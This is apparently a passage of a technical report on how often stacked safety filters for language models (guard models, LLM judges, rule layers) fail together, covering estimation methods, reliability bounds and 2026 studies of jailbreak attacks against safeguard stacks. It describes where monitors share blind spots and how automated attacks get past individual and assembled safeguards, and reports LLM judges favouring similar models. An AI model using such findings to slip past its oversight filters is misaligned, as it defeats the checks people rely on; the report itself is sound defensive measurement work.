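Normalisation doesn't help when guard models wrongly flag the same benign prompts. In a test from *Safety Reconstructed* on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite all became more prone to false alarms as the number of such words increased. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms. In the normal-score example, this kind of correlation on benign inputs harmed the average most. An average of the first three models would probably share their weakness, while an OR stack of all four would raise every false alarm that any of them raised.

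Some filters return no score to average. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guardrails, compares only final verdicts because many commercial services, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, do not expose a score. For guard models such as LlamaGuard, one can derive a score from the probability of the output token, but *Poly-Guard* finds no clear evidence that these probabilities are calibrated. A developer who combines services that return only verdicts can use only the OR rule or another rule based on verdicts. If a service also has no adjustable threshold, its false alarms use up a fixed part of the total false-alarm allowance, and the other filters must stay within the rest.

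## Estimating the joint miss rate

A developer has millions of inputs from ordinary traffic but labels for almost none of them, so a method that needed no labels would be very useful. For averaged predictors, unlabelled data are enough to estimate the ambiguity, but not the average member error. Krogh and Vedelsby estimated the average member error from the labelled training examples they had withheld from each network. In their square-wave experiment, the error calculated from the two estimates agreed well with the true error.

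Under the OR rule, this approach fails because two filters that both miss a harmful prompt agree, just as they do on an ordinary benign prompt, so the ambiguity is zero in both cases.

### Disagreement in unlabelled traffic

The table shows invented traffic of one million inputs, 1,000 of them harmful. Each filter misses 10% of harmful inputs, as in the running example, and independently raises false alarms on 1% of benign ones.

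| Verdicts | Benign inputs | Harmful inputs, independent misses | Harmful inputs, φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 100 | 810 | 837 |
| Only one flags | 19,780 | 180 | 126 |
| Both pass | 979,120 | 10 | 37 |

When φ rises from 0 to 0.3, nearly four times as many harmful inputs get through, but total disagreements only fall from 19,960 to 19,906. Chance alone makes the number of benign disagreements vary by about 140 from one such batch of traffic to the next. A rise in each filter's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.003% would also cancel that drop.

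The number of double flags is a slightly better signal, since it rises from 910 to 937. But 33 extra harmful inputs with independent misses would produce the same increase, and so would 27 extra shared false alarms. Without labels, an engineer can't tell which explanation is right.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Two filters produce four counts, which give three independent proportions. These depend on seven unknowns: the share of harmful inputs, two miss rates, two false alarm rates, and the covariances of the misses and of the false alarms. With k filters there are 2ᵏ − 1 proportions and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns, so adding filters widens the gap. Three filters give seven proportions, enough to solve for the seven unknowns that remain if errors are independent within each class. But that assumption rules out the correlation the engineer wants to measure.

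### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between what two searches found to estimate how many items both missed. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen's 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord and Lincoln's 1930 estimate of waterfowl numbers. They say it applies to any search by two or more people for a finite number of items.

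If filter A catches n₁ harmful inputs, filter B catches n₂ and both catch n₁₂, then B has caught a share n₁₂/n₁ of A's catches. The method assumes that B catches the same share of all N harmful inputs, so

N ≈ n₁n₂/n₁₂.

Subtracting the inputs that at least one filter caught leaves an estimate of the joint misses:

(caught only by A) × (caught only by B) / (caught by both).

If misses are independent, the estimate for the running example is 90 × 90/810 = 10, which is correct. The next table shows the estimate for other values of φ.

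| φ | Caught by both | Caught only by A (and only by B) | Estimated joint misses | True joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 81 | 8.0 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 837 | 63 | 4.7 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 855 | 45 | 2.4 | 55 |
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The estimated number of joint misses falls as the true number rises. If the same inputs are easy for both filters, their catches overlap heavily, which under this method implies that the filters have found nearly everything.

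*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method's assumptions and lists counting the software faults in a large codebase as one application. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the version for two inspectors, which needs only the number of defects that each found alone and the number that both found. Code reviewers probably overlook many of the same subtle faults, which would bias the estimate in the same direction as for filters.

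Capture–recapture also requires someone to check whether each flagged input is harmful. In the traffic above, the filters flag about 20,900 inputs, of which fewer than 1,000 are harmful. If an engineer counted every flagged input as harmful, the formula would estimate about 109,000 joint misses instead of 10.

Some estimators allow for dependence. For two filters, the exact relation is

joint misses = ω × (caught only by A) × (caught only by B) / (caught by both),

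where ω is the odds ratio, another measure of association. It is 1 for independent misses and 7.8 in the running example at φ = 0.3. The catches alone cannot reveal ω, because calculating it requires the number of joint misses. An engineer can only try a range of plausible values and report how much the answer changes. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a paper on disease registries, cites a sensitivity analysis for two data sources and a three-source model that estimates how many cases a cancer registry missed.

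With three filters, a common approach allows dependence in every pair but assumes that the odds ratio for any two filters is the same whether or not the third catches the input. If the filters are interchangeable, the estimate is

(caught by all three) × (s₁/s₂)³,

where s₁ is the number of inputs that only one particular filter catches, and s₂ is the number that a particular pair catches and the third misses. The table applies this to two of the earlier populations, with independent training draws, and to stacks P and Q.

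| 1,000 harmful inputs | Estimated joint misses | True joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.05 on 90% of inputs, 0.6 on 10% | 28 | 22 |
| θ = 0.05 on 90%, 0.5 on 8%, 1 on 2% | 11 | 30 |
| Stack P | 420 | 0 |
| Stack Q | 1.6 | 20 |

The estimate is fairly good for the first population, where two levels of difficulty cause all the dependence. It is much too low for the second, because inputs that no filter ever catches never appear in the overlaps. In P and Q, the odds ratio for two filters depends strongly on the third filter's verdict, and the estimate is useless.

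### Sampling what the stack passes

Having people label a random sample of the inputs that the stack let through gives an unbiased estimate of how many of those inputs are harmful. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) propose this method in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* for the reports on automated moderation that EU law requires from social media platforms. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million public comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones, and 4.1% of the comments it passed were toxic.

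To estimate a small share p to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence, random sampling needs about 96/p labels. That is roughly 2,300 labels for the keyword filter and 96,000 if one passed item in 1,000 is harmful. In the traffic example at φ = 0.3, 37 of the 979,157 inputs that the stack passed are harmful, so random sampling would need about 2.5 million labels, which is more than the number of inputs available to label.

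Wei and colleagues used stratified sampling to reduce the number of labels needed, by up to half in the best version. A classifier scored the passed comments and sorted them into groups, and a small first round of labeling showed which groups needed more labels. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels. For a stack, though, the classifier may give joint misses the same low scores that the filters did. The joint misses then fall into a huge group of apparently harmless inputs, and a sample from that group may well contain none of them.

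Making one of the two searches a random sample that people label can also repair capture–recapture, because the sample is independent of the filters by design. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) compares such estimates with those from a random sample alone, in simulations with about 1,000 true cases of a disease. With a sample of 300, the standard deviation was 239 cases for capture–recapture and 278 for random sampling alone. This improvement is far too small to make one-in-a-million harms measurable.

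### How many harmful inputs a test needs

Developers usually avoid searching through traffic by running the filters on a collection of inputs that people have already labelled as harmful. They can then count the joint misses directly. If the true joint miss rate is q, the probability of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

q ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Zero joint misses in 1,000 harmful inputs therefore bounds the rate at 0.3% with 95% confidence. A claim of at most 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 labelled harmful inputs without a single joint miss. If one occurs, the same claim needs about 47,000.

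Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. They require that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that testers can judge every result correctly. Both conditions are hard to meet for safety filters because attackers choose the inputs and people disagree about what is harmful.

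The tests may not be independent either. Suppose a developer generates 30,000 prompts from 300 templates, and the filters treat all prompts from one template alike. The 30,000 prompts then provide only as much evidence as 300 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still obtain a conservative bound.

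When some joint misses occur, an exact interval gives the range of rates compatible with the count. The upper end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed count or fewer is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed count or more is 2.5%. This works for small counts, where the usual normal approximation fails. The interval runs from about 2.6% to 5.1% for 37 joint misses in 1,000 inputs, and from about 1.1% to 9.9% for 4 in 100.

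Yang uses these intervals throughout. On one set of 129 harmful actions, the rule layer had no joint misses with any of the judges. This result is compatible with any joint miss rate up to 2.8%, so Yang reports only a lower bound on the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. A stack with 2 joint misses in 560 actions has an interval from about 0.04% to 1.3%, a thirtyfold range.

The miss correlation φ is even less stable than the joint miss rate when filters rarely miss. If two filters each miss 2 of 1,000 harmful inputs, φ is about 0 if they share no misses, 0.5 if they share one and 1 if they share both. A single prompt can therefore change the conclusion from independence to strong correlation. If a filter misses nothing, its miss indicator has zero variance and φ is undefined. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model as their main target because, on a model that resists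 most attacks, too few would have succeeded to measure how the safeguards' failures overlap.

A test that finds no significant correlation doesn't establish independence. Yang also tested whether the odds ratio between the rule layer and each judge lay between 1/2 and 2, but could not establish this for any of the four pairs. For three of them, the data were too sparse to establish it even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. One interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

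### Errors in the labels

If annotators and filters misunderstand the same kind of input, the test can undercount joint misses. Suppose that 37 of 1,000 harmful prompts get past both filters and φ is 0.3, but annotators label 27 of those 37 as benign because they follow the same faulty guide that produced the training labels. The test then shows 10 joint misses among 973 harmful prompts, and the estimated φ is only 0.07.

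The opposite error, labelling benign prompts as harmful, creates false joint misses. In another invented test, 10,000 prompts are labelled harmful, but 50 of them are benign and both filters correctly pass them. Each filter independently misses 1% of the truly harmful prompts. The true joint miss rate is 0.01%, but the measured rate is 0.51% and the measured φ is 0.33. A labelling error of half a percent therefore makes independent filters look substantially correlated. To verify a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs labels that are wrong less often than that, at least on the inputs that every filter passes.

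False joint misses are fairly easy to find by re-examining the few inputs that were labelled harmful and passed every filter. Hidden joint misses are among the much larger number of inputs labelled benign. Relabelling all of these with another model may not help if that model misses the same harmful inputs.

For one of Yang's three data sets, an independent annotator relabelled all 224 candidate cases without seeing the original labels, and the study discarded the 31 cases where the labels disagreed. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but cases that people find ambiguous may also be hard for filters, so the measured joint miss rate may be too low. Scoring rules can matter as much as labels. Counting a "review" verdict as a miss raised one judge's miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8% and reversed five of the study's conclusions.

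### Grouping inputs by difficulty

To find out how much of the overlap comes from hard inputs, researchers can group the test set by difficulty and multiply the filters' miss rates within each group. If the sum of these products, weighted by group size, matches the observed joint miss rate, difficulty explains the whole excess over independence.

In the earlier population, where θ is 0.05 on 900 inputs and 0.6 on the other 100, two filters with independent training draws jointly miss about 38 inputs. Multiplying their overall miss rates predicts 11 joint misses. Multiplying their miss rates within each group predicts about 2 joint misses on the easier inputs and 36 on the harder ones, which add up to the correct total.

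But θ can't be observed directly, so researchers usually estimate difficulty from how many other filters miss an input, and this estimate contains errors. Suppose it places 40 of the hard inputs in the easier group and 40 easier ones in the hard group. The same calculation then predicts only 19 joint misses, so difficulty appears to explain 31% of the excess when it actually explains all of it. The method can also overstate the role of difficulty. If the other filters share training data with the pair, their misses partly reflect this shared training, and the method attributes its effect to difficulty. In Yang's data, the share attributed to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other filters supplied the estimate and how "review" verdicts were counted.

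Grouping is more dependable for adjusting to a different mix of inputs. The pair above misses 0.25% of the easier inputs and 36% of the hard ones. If attackers made half of the harmful traffic hard, the joint miss rate would rise from 3.8% to 18%, provided the rates within each group stayed the same.

### Conservative bounds

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems face the same difficulty, because the failure rates are too low to measure and there is no reason to assume that failures are independent. Littlewood worked on the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which has two systems that can each shut it down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

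Littlewood and Rushby suggest asking a different question about the simpler channel. Instead of estimating how often it fails, an assessor estimates the probability that it has any fault at all. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and let u_B be the probability that channel B is imperfect. Then

probability of system failure ≤ p_A × u_B.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The proof assumes the worst case, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B has a fault is a fixed property of B, so learning it does not change the probability that A fails on a given demand. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, although the two channels' failure rates cannot be multiplied in this way.

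For example, if filter A misses 10% of harmful inputs and there is a 5% probability that filter B ever misses any, the bound is 0.5%. This bound averages over two possibilities, that B is perfect and that it is not. If B is imperfect, the joint miss rate could be as high as 10%.

The probabilities p_A and u_B are uncertain, and a misunderstanding of the safety requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for such common faults, which makes the bound C + p_A × u_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible value for C in critical systems. A filter developer would probably need a much larger value, because a safety policy can easily omit a whole category of harm. With C at 1%, the bound in the example rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

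Few safety filters could support a claim of perfection. A rule that blocks every deletion command an agent can issue might support one if the set of commands is small and fixed, but a filter that interprets free text could not. Littlewood and Rushby note that a single failure in testing refutes the claim, which excludes the rule layer in Yang's study.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure rate is at most some very small number ε. If v_B is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

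ε(1 − v_B) + p_A × v_B.

The result depends heavily on what the assessor can rule out. In one of their examples, ε is 1 in 10 million. The assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that v_B is below 1%. The bound on the expected failure rate is still about 5%, because the remaining 5% of doubt includes the worst possible values of both. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 1 in 1,000 and v_B at most 10%, the bound falls to about 5 in a million.

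Zhao and colleagues also criticise a common shortcut, in which engineers overstate each channel's failure rate and then multiply the rates, hoping this makes up for any dependence between channels. They know of no rigorous way to compare the two effects. For two filters that each miss 1% of harmful inputs with φ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.307%. Doubling both miss rates before multiplying gives only 0.04%. Reaching the true figure would require raising each miss rate to about 5.5%.

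Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, put this kind of reasoning on a formal footing. Their assessor states a probability that the channels' failures are "not worse than independence", meaning that they coincide no more often than independent failures would. A simple calculation shows how much the remaining doubt matters. If a developer is 90% confident of this for two filters that each miss 1%, and assumes complete overlap otherwise, the expected joint miss rate is at most

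0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%,

about 11 times the product of the miss rates. Even 90% confidence would be hard to justify for two filters from one training process, since Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that such filters do worse than independence on average.

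## What measurements of stacked language-model filters have found

Two studies from 2026 measured how often the safeguards in a stack fail together. Yang tested filters that screen agents' actions, using a fixed set of labelled examples and no attacker adapting to the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, using an automated attacker that was told which safeguard it faced.

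### Rules and judges on a fixed set of actions

Yang used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. According to the labels, a filter should block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180. Yang leaves the warning cases out of both error rates. The stack has one rule layer and four language-model judges. Three of the judges are Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the records list the fourth as GPT-5.5. The judges did not see the written description that accompanies each action, because it often reveals the answer. When Yang showed these descriptions to a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, its misses on one data set fell to zero.

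If "review" verdicts count as catches, the rule layer misses 75 of the 560 harmful actions, and the Haiku and Opus judges miss 59 each. The table compares two pairs of filters with what would be expected if their misses were independent.

| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Observed joint misses | φ | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | −0.02 | 2.06 |
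| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 0.43 | 1.32 |

Multiplying the filters' individual miss rates predicts how often both miss the same harmful action well for the rule layer and the Opus judge, but the prediction is almost five times too low for the Opus and Haiku judges. Opus misses about one harmful action in ten overall, but about half of those that Haiku misses. The other pairs follow the same pattern.

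| | Rule layer with a judge (four pairs) | Two judges (six pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Median φ, "review" as a catch | 0.002 | 0.342 |
| Median φ, "review" as a miss | 0.014 | 0.430 |
| Equivalent layers, "review" as a catch | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.21 to 1.57 |
| Equivalent layers, "review" as a miss | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Pairs with a significant correlation, either way | 0 | 6 |

Judges from different companies were not clearly more independent than judges from the same company. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with each of the other four gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.43 layers, though Yang tested it on only two of the three data sets. Adding more judges also had a limited effect. When "review" counted as a miss, all four original judges missed the same 19 actions and were equivalent to 1.65 layers. Adding the rule layer reduced these joint misses to 2.

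The rule layer did much worse on unfamiliar actions. Its developers had tuned it on one of the three data sets and added rules after testing it on another, and it missed about 6% of harmful actions in each. In the third set, which covers cloud services that the default rules do not target, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). If two filters are independent, one that lets through half of the harmful actions can at best halve the other's misses.

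This difference between data sets also helps explain why φ is close to zero in the combined data. Yang's figures imply that the Opus judge missed only one harmful action in the cloud set, where most of the rule layer's misses were, and 58 in the other two sets. The filters were weak on different sets, an example of the negative difficulty covariance that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. Within each set, their misses may overlap somewhat. Seven joint misses occurred in total, compared with about four expected if misses were independent within each set. Yang estimates a within-set odds ratio of 2.2 for this pair, which is not significantly different from 1. A deployment that handles only one kind of action might therefore have more joint misses than the combined data suggest.

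### What an additional filter contributes

Yang also counted how many harmful actions a new filter catches that an existing stack misses. If "review" counts as a miss, 32 actions get past all three Claude judges. The GPT-5.5 judge catches 13 of these and the rule layer catches 28, although the rule layer has a higher miss rate on its own (13.9% versus 9.8%). If "review" counts as a catch, 26 actions get past all three Claude judges, and the GPT-5.5 judge catches 21 of them and the rule layer 22. The difference nearly disappears because eight of the GPT-5.5 judge's 21 catches were "review" verdicts.

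Improving a single filter may not improve the stack at all. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught no additional actions that any group of three judges had missed. In the cloud set, all four judges already caught every additional action that the new rules caught. By contrast, the much weaker blocklist of 50 patterns caught two or three of the actions that each group of three judges had missed.

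The cloud rules also show a limitation of multiplication-equivalent layers as a measure. In the cloud set, the rules reduced the rule layer's own misses but did not change the misses it shared with any judge. The number of equivalent layers for the pair of the rule layer and Opus therefore fell from 2.05 to 1.88, although the pair let through exactly as much harm as before. The measure can fall this way whenever one filter improves on inputs that the other already catches.

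### How far these results extend

Yang's equivalence test did not show independence between the rule layer and any of the four judges. The Sonnet judge came closest. When "review" counted as a miss, its pair with the rule layer passed the test, but not after a correction for testing four pairs at once.

When the other two judges were used to measure difficulty, it explained 54% or 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how "review" was counted. Adding the rule layer to the measure lowered these shares to 32% and 48%, because the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges. Yang also tested whether the judges shared a weakness to disguised commands. At a given level of difficulty, pairs of judges missed these actions together less often than other actions, but in the narrower of the two tests, no pair had more than three joint misses of disguised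 commands.

The results depended heavily on whether a "review" verdict counted as a catch or a miss, because the GPT-5.5 judge gave that verdict for 47 harmful actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges. GPT-5.5 appeared to be the most accurate judge, and the one whose misses overlapped least with the others', only when "review" counted as a catch.

Each judge's miss rate also changed between test runs. A newer Sonnet version missed 95 harmful actions, while an older one missed 21. Even with the same recorded version, Opus missed 48 actions in one collection and 72 in another that presented the tasks differently. During one collection, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different Opus version from the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those batches only the recorded model name revealed the change. The difference between pairing the rule layer with a judge and pairing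 two judges was more stable. With model versions fixed and "review" counted as a miss, the rule layer and a judge were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18 layers, and two judges to 1.20 to 1.37.

The difference was much smaller on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky code from another research team. On 558 of its examples, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges each missed 336 to 407. On the scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the original data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer's misses still overlapped less with a judge's than two judges' misses did with each other, but they were far from independent.

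Filters can also share false alarms even when their misses appear unrelated. On 246 benign actions, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms. They shared six, whereas independence would predict about one. Under the OR rule, the pair therefore blocks 28 benign actions instead of about 33.

### Three quantities under attack

An attacker can prepare a different prompt for each safeguard, so there are several ways to define joint failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three:

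- Shared vulnerability by behaviour is the tendency of two safeguards to fail on the same kinds of harmful request, when the attacker may use a different prompt against each.
- Joint failure on one input means that two safeguards both fail on an identical prompt. The identity for the joint miss rate describes this quantity.
- Failure of the assembled stack means that the attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together in their deployed order.

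Suppose one prompt gets a request for fraud instructions past filter A, and a different prompt gets the same request past filter B. Both filters are vulnerable to that request, but if each would block the prompt that works on the other, neither prompt gets past the pair. The attacker would need a third prompt that works on both, and testing each filter separately doesn't show whether one exists.

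Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests and two open-weight models, mainly Vicuna-7B. They repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. The seven safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two statistical filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that sends the model several altered copies of the prompt. They ran the attack three times against each safeguard and used another language model to judge the answers.

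Only harmful answers counted as failures, so a filter that never blocks anything has the same failure rate as the unprotected model, not 100%. Without safeguards, the attack on Vicuna succeeded in 74% of attempts. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the altered copies to 65%. With any one of the other five safeguards, the success rate was between 72% and 75%.

### Correlation without any safeguards

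Two runs of the attack against the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests. Their results had an average correlation of 0.62 across three estimates, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No filter was present, so this correlation came from the requests, the model, the attack and the grading. Alotaibi and Ahmed use it as a baseline for the correlation between safeguards.

The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Only five exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, much less than the differences among the three baseline estimates. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11, because that model failed too rarely for its failures to vary much with anything else.

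A correlation near 0.62 means that the attack's results against two safeguards were about as similar as its results from two runs without any safeguard. The experiment therefore can't show that the safeguards share a weakness beyond that of the model they protect, but the correlation isn't evidence of independence either.

Much of the correlation arose because the unprotected model gave harmful answers to some requests more easily than to others. After adjusting for this difficulty, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. In a statistical model that gave each request its own difficulty, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. On Llama-2, the same adjustment removed only 34%, so the share due to difficulty is not a fixed property of the safeguards.

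Grading errors do not seem to have produced the main result. One author labelled a selection of answers without seeing the automatic verdicts. With these labels, the baseline moved only to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

### The same prompt for every safeguard

To measure joint failure on individual inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. One of the text filters and one of the probes blocked none of them, so both returned exactly what the unprotected model would have answered. Their correlation of 1 therefore does not show that they share all their weaknesses. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, and the guard model blocked 786.

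The lower a safeguard's correlation with the unprotected model, the more the safeguard changes the outcome. This correlation was 1 for the two inactive filters, 0.44 for the method that uses altered copies, and 0.07 for the guard model. In the 18 pairs where at most one safeguard changed how the model answered, the correlation between the two safeguards was within 0.04 of the smaller of their correlations with the unprotected model. Most of the correlations between safeguards therefore reflected only how little the safeguards changed the outcome. These results come from one run of the attack, so their variation between runs is unknown.

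On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A filter that blocks most attack prompts may therefore prevent little harm, and a developer can detect this only by also running the prompts without the filter.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked whole stacks. They compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests, namely the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed when attacked alone.

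| Stack on Vicuna | Attack success against the whole stack | Prediction from separate tests | Attack success against the best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| The two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| One text filter and the altered copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The six-layer stack failed more often than predicted. It still outperformed its best single safeguard by about 7 percentage points, but none of the four pairs of safeguards attacked outperformed the better safeguard in the pair. Too few attacks on the seven-layer stack succeeded to test the prediction.

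Multiplying the six separate failure rates would have predicted 14%. This calculation is especially misleading here because the failure rates include the model's own refusals. Six filters that did nothing would each have a failure rate of 74%, yet multiplying their rates would predict about 16%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference between 57% and 47% to interactions between the safeguards, but the attack's randomness may explain much of it. Without safeguards, the attack succeeds on 74% of requests. At a correlation of 0.62, two separate runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Separate tests of two filters that have no effect would therefore predict a failure rate of 67%, although one attack on the assembled pair would succeed 74% of the time. This 7-point difference is close to the differences of 7 to 9 points in the four pairs they tested. With six safeguards, the prediction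 requires six separate attacks to succeed on the same request, so chance failures could lower it further.

Interactions are a more convincing explanation for the false refusals, because the benign prompts did not come from a random search. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, Vicuna refused 60 of 100 benign prompts with at least one of them. With the safeguards stacked, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Both counts include the eight prompts that Vicuna refused without any safeguards. On another set of 400 benign prompts, the stack refused 99.5%, compared with the 90% predicted from testing the safeguards individually.

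The stack would have refused exactly those 60 prompts under the OR rule if the inputs had been unaltered. But the system prompt and the altered copies change the input, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. An engineer with only the separate results would have underestimated refusals of ordinary users' prompts by more than a quarter.

### A different attack and a different model

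Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests with another kind of automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Its success rate was only 22% against the unprotected model, but it was 19% against the guard model, where the original attack's rate was 3%. The most effective safeguard in the original test thus gave little visible protection against the second attack. The 22% and 19% rates come from separate searches, so they do not measure the guard model's effect on identical prompts.

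The baseline correlation for this attack was 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded it, by 0.03. The conclusion about correlation was therefore the same for both attacks, although the conclusion about the guard model differed.

The results for Llama-2 were less informative. The original attack succeeded on about 15% of requests without safeguards, and the three estimates of the baseline were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, no pair of safeguards appeared to exceed the baseline, but that result did not hold after a third run. The six-layer stack failed on 6.3% of requests, compared with a predicted 1.3%. None of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused every benign prompt in both test sets.

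### Correlated errors in other uses of language models

Studies of language models on other tasks also found many shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

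These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not equivalent to φ. A filter that can only flag or pass has one possible wrong verdict on a harmful input, so two such filters that both miss it will always agree. The results suggest that models learn similar misconceptions, but can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate.

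Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from their accuracy. On harmful inputs, the version of their measure that ignores probabilities equals φ for filters with only two verdicts and equal miss rates. They report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that language-model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. A filter that judges a model's answers may therefore accept the kinds of mistake it would make itself.

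Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The mean φ between their errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes,

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The variance and covariance terms in Ueda and Nakano's formula determine how many independent judges would give an average with the same variance as the panel's. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean φ to 0.456. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families.

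Kohli measured each question's difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the difference between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. This is far below the shares in the two filter studies, perhaps because the questions that divide people are not always hard for models. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because each study defined the excess differently.

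An OR rule can still help when correlated errors make a majority vote useless. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. Fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent, but the best judge alone was wrong on 282. If these errors were misses, an OR stack would reduce the miss rate from 28.2% to 5.1%, but it would also combine all the judges' false alarms. By Yang's measure, this reduction would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

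A legal benchmark gave a similar result. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Security researchers studied combinations of detectors before language models were in common use. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop et al., 2011) and *Does Malware Detection Improve with Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Gashi et al., 2013) report the measured gain from combining different commercial antivirus engines run on the same inputs. Yang describes these researchers as asking the same question about an earlier class of detector.

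### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Yang's φ measures how much judges tend to fail on the same inputs, within a fixed set of actions. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main correlations measure how much safeguards tend to be vulnerable on the same behaviours, with each safeguard facing different prompts. Yang compares the judges' correlations with a range of 0.30 to 0.75 from an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, but Alotaibi and Ahmed now say that version measured shared vulnerability and described it as failure on the same inputs. The similar numbers are therefore not evidence that the two studies found the same effect.

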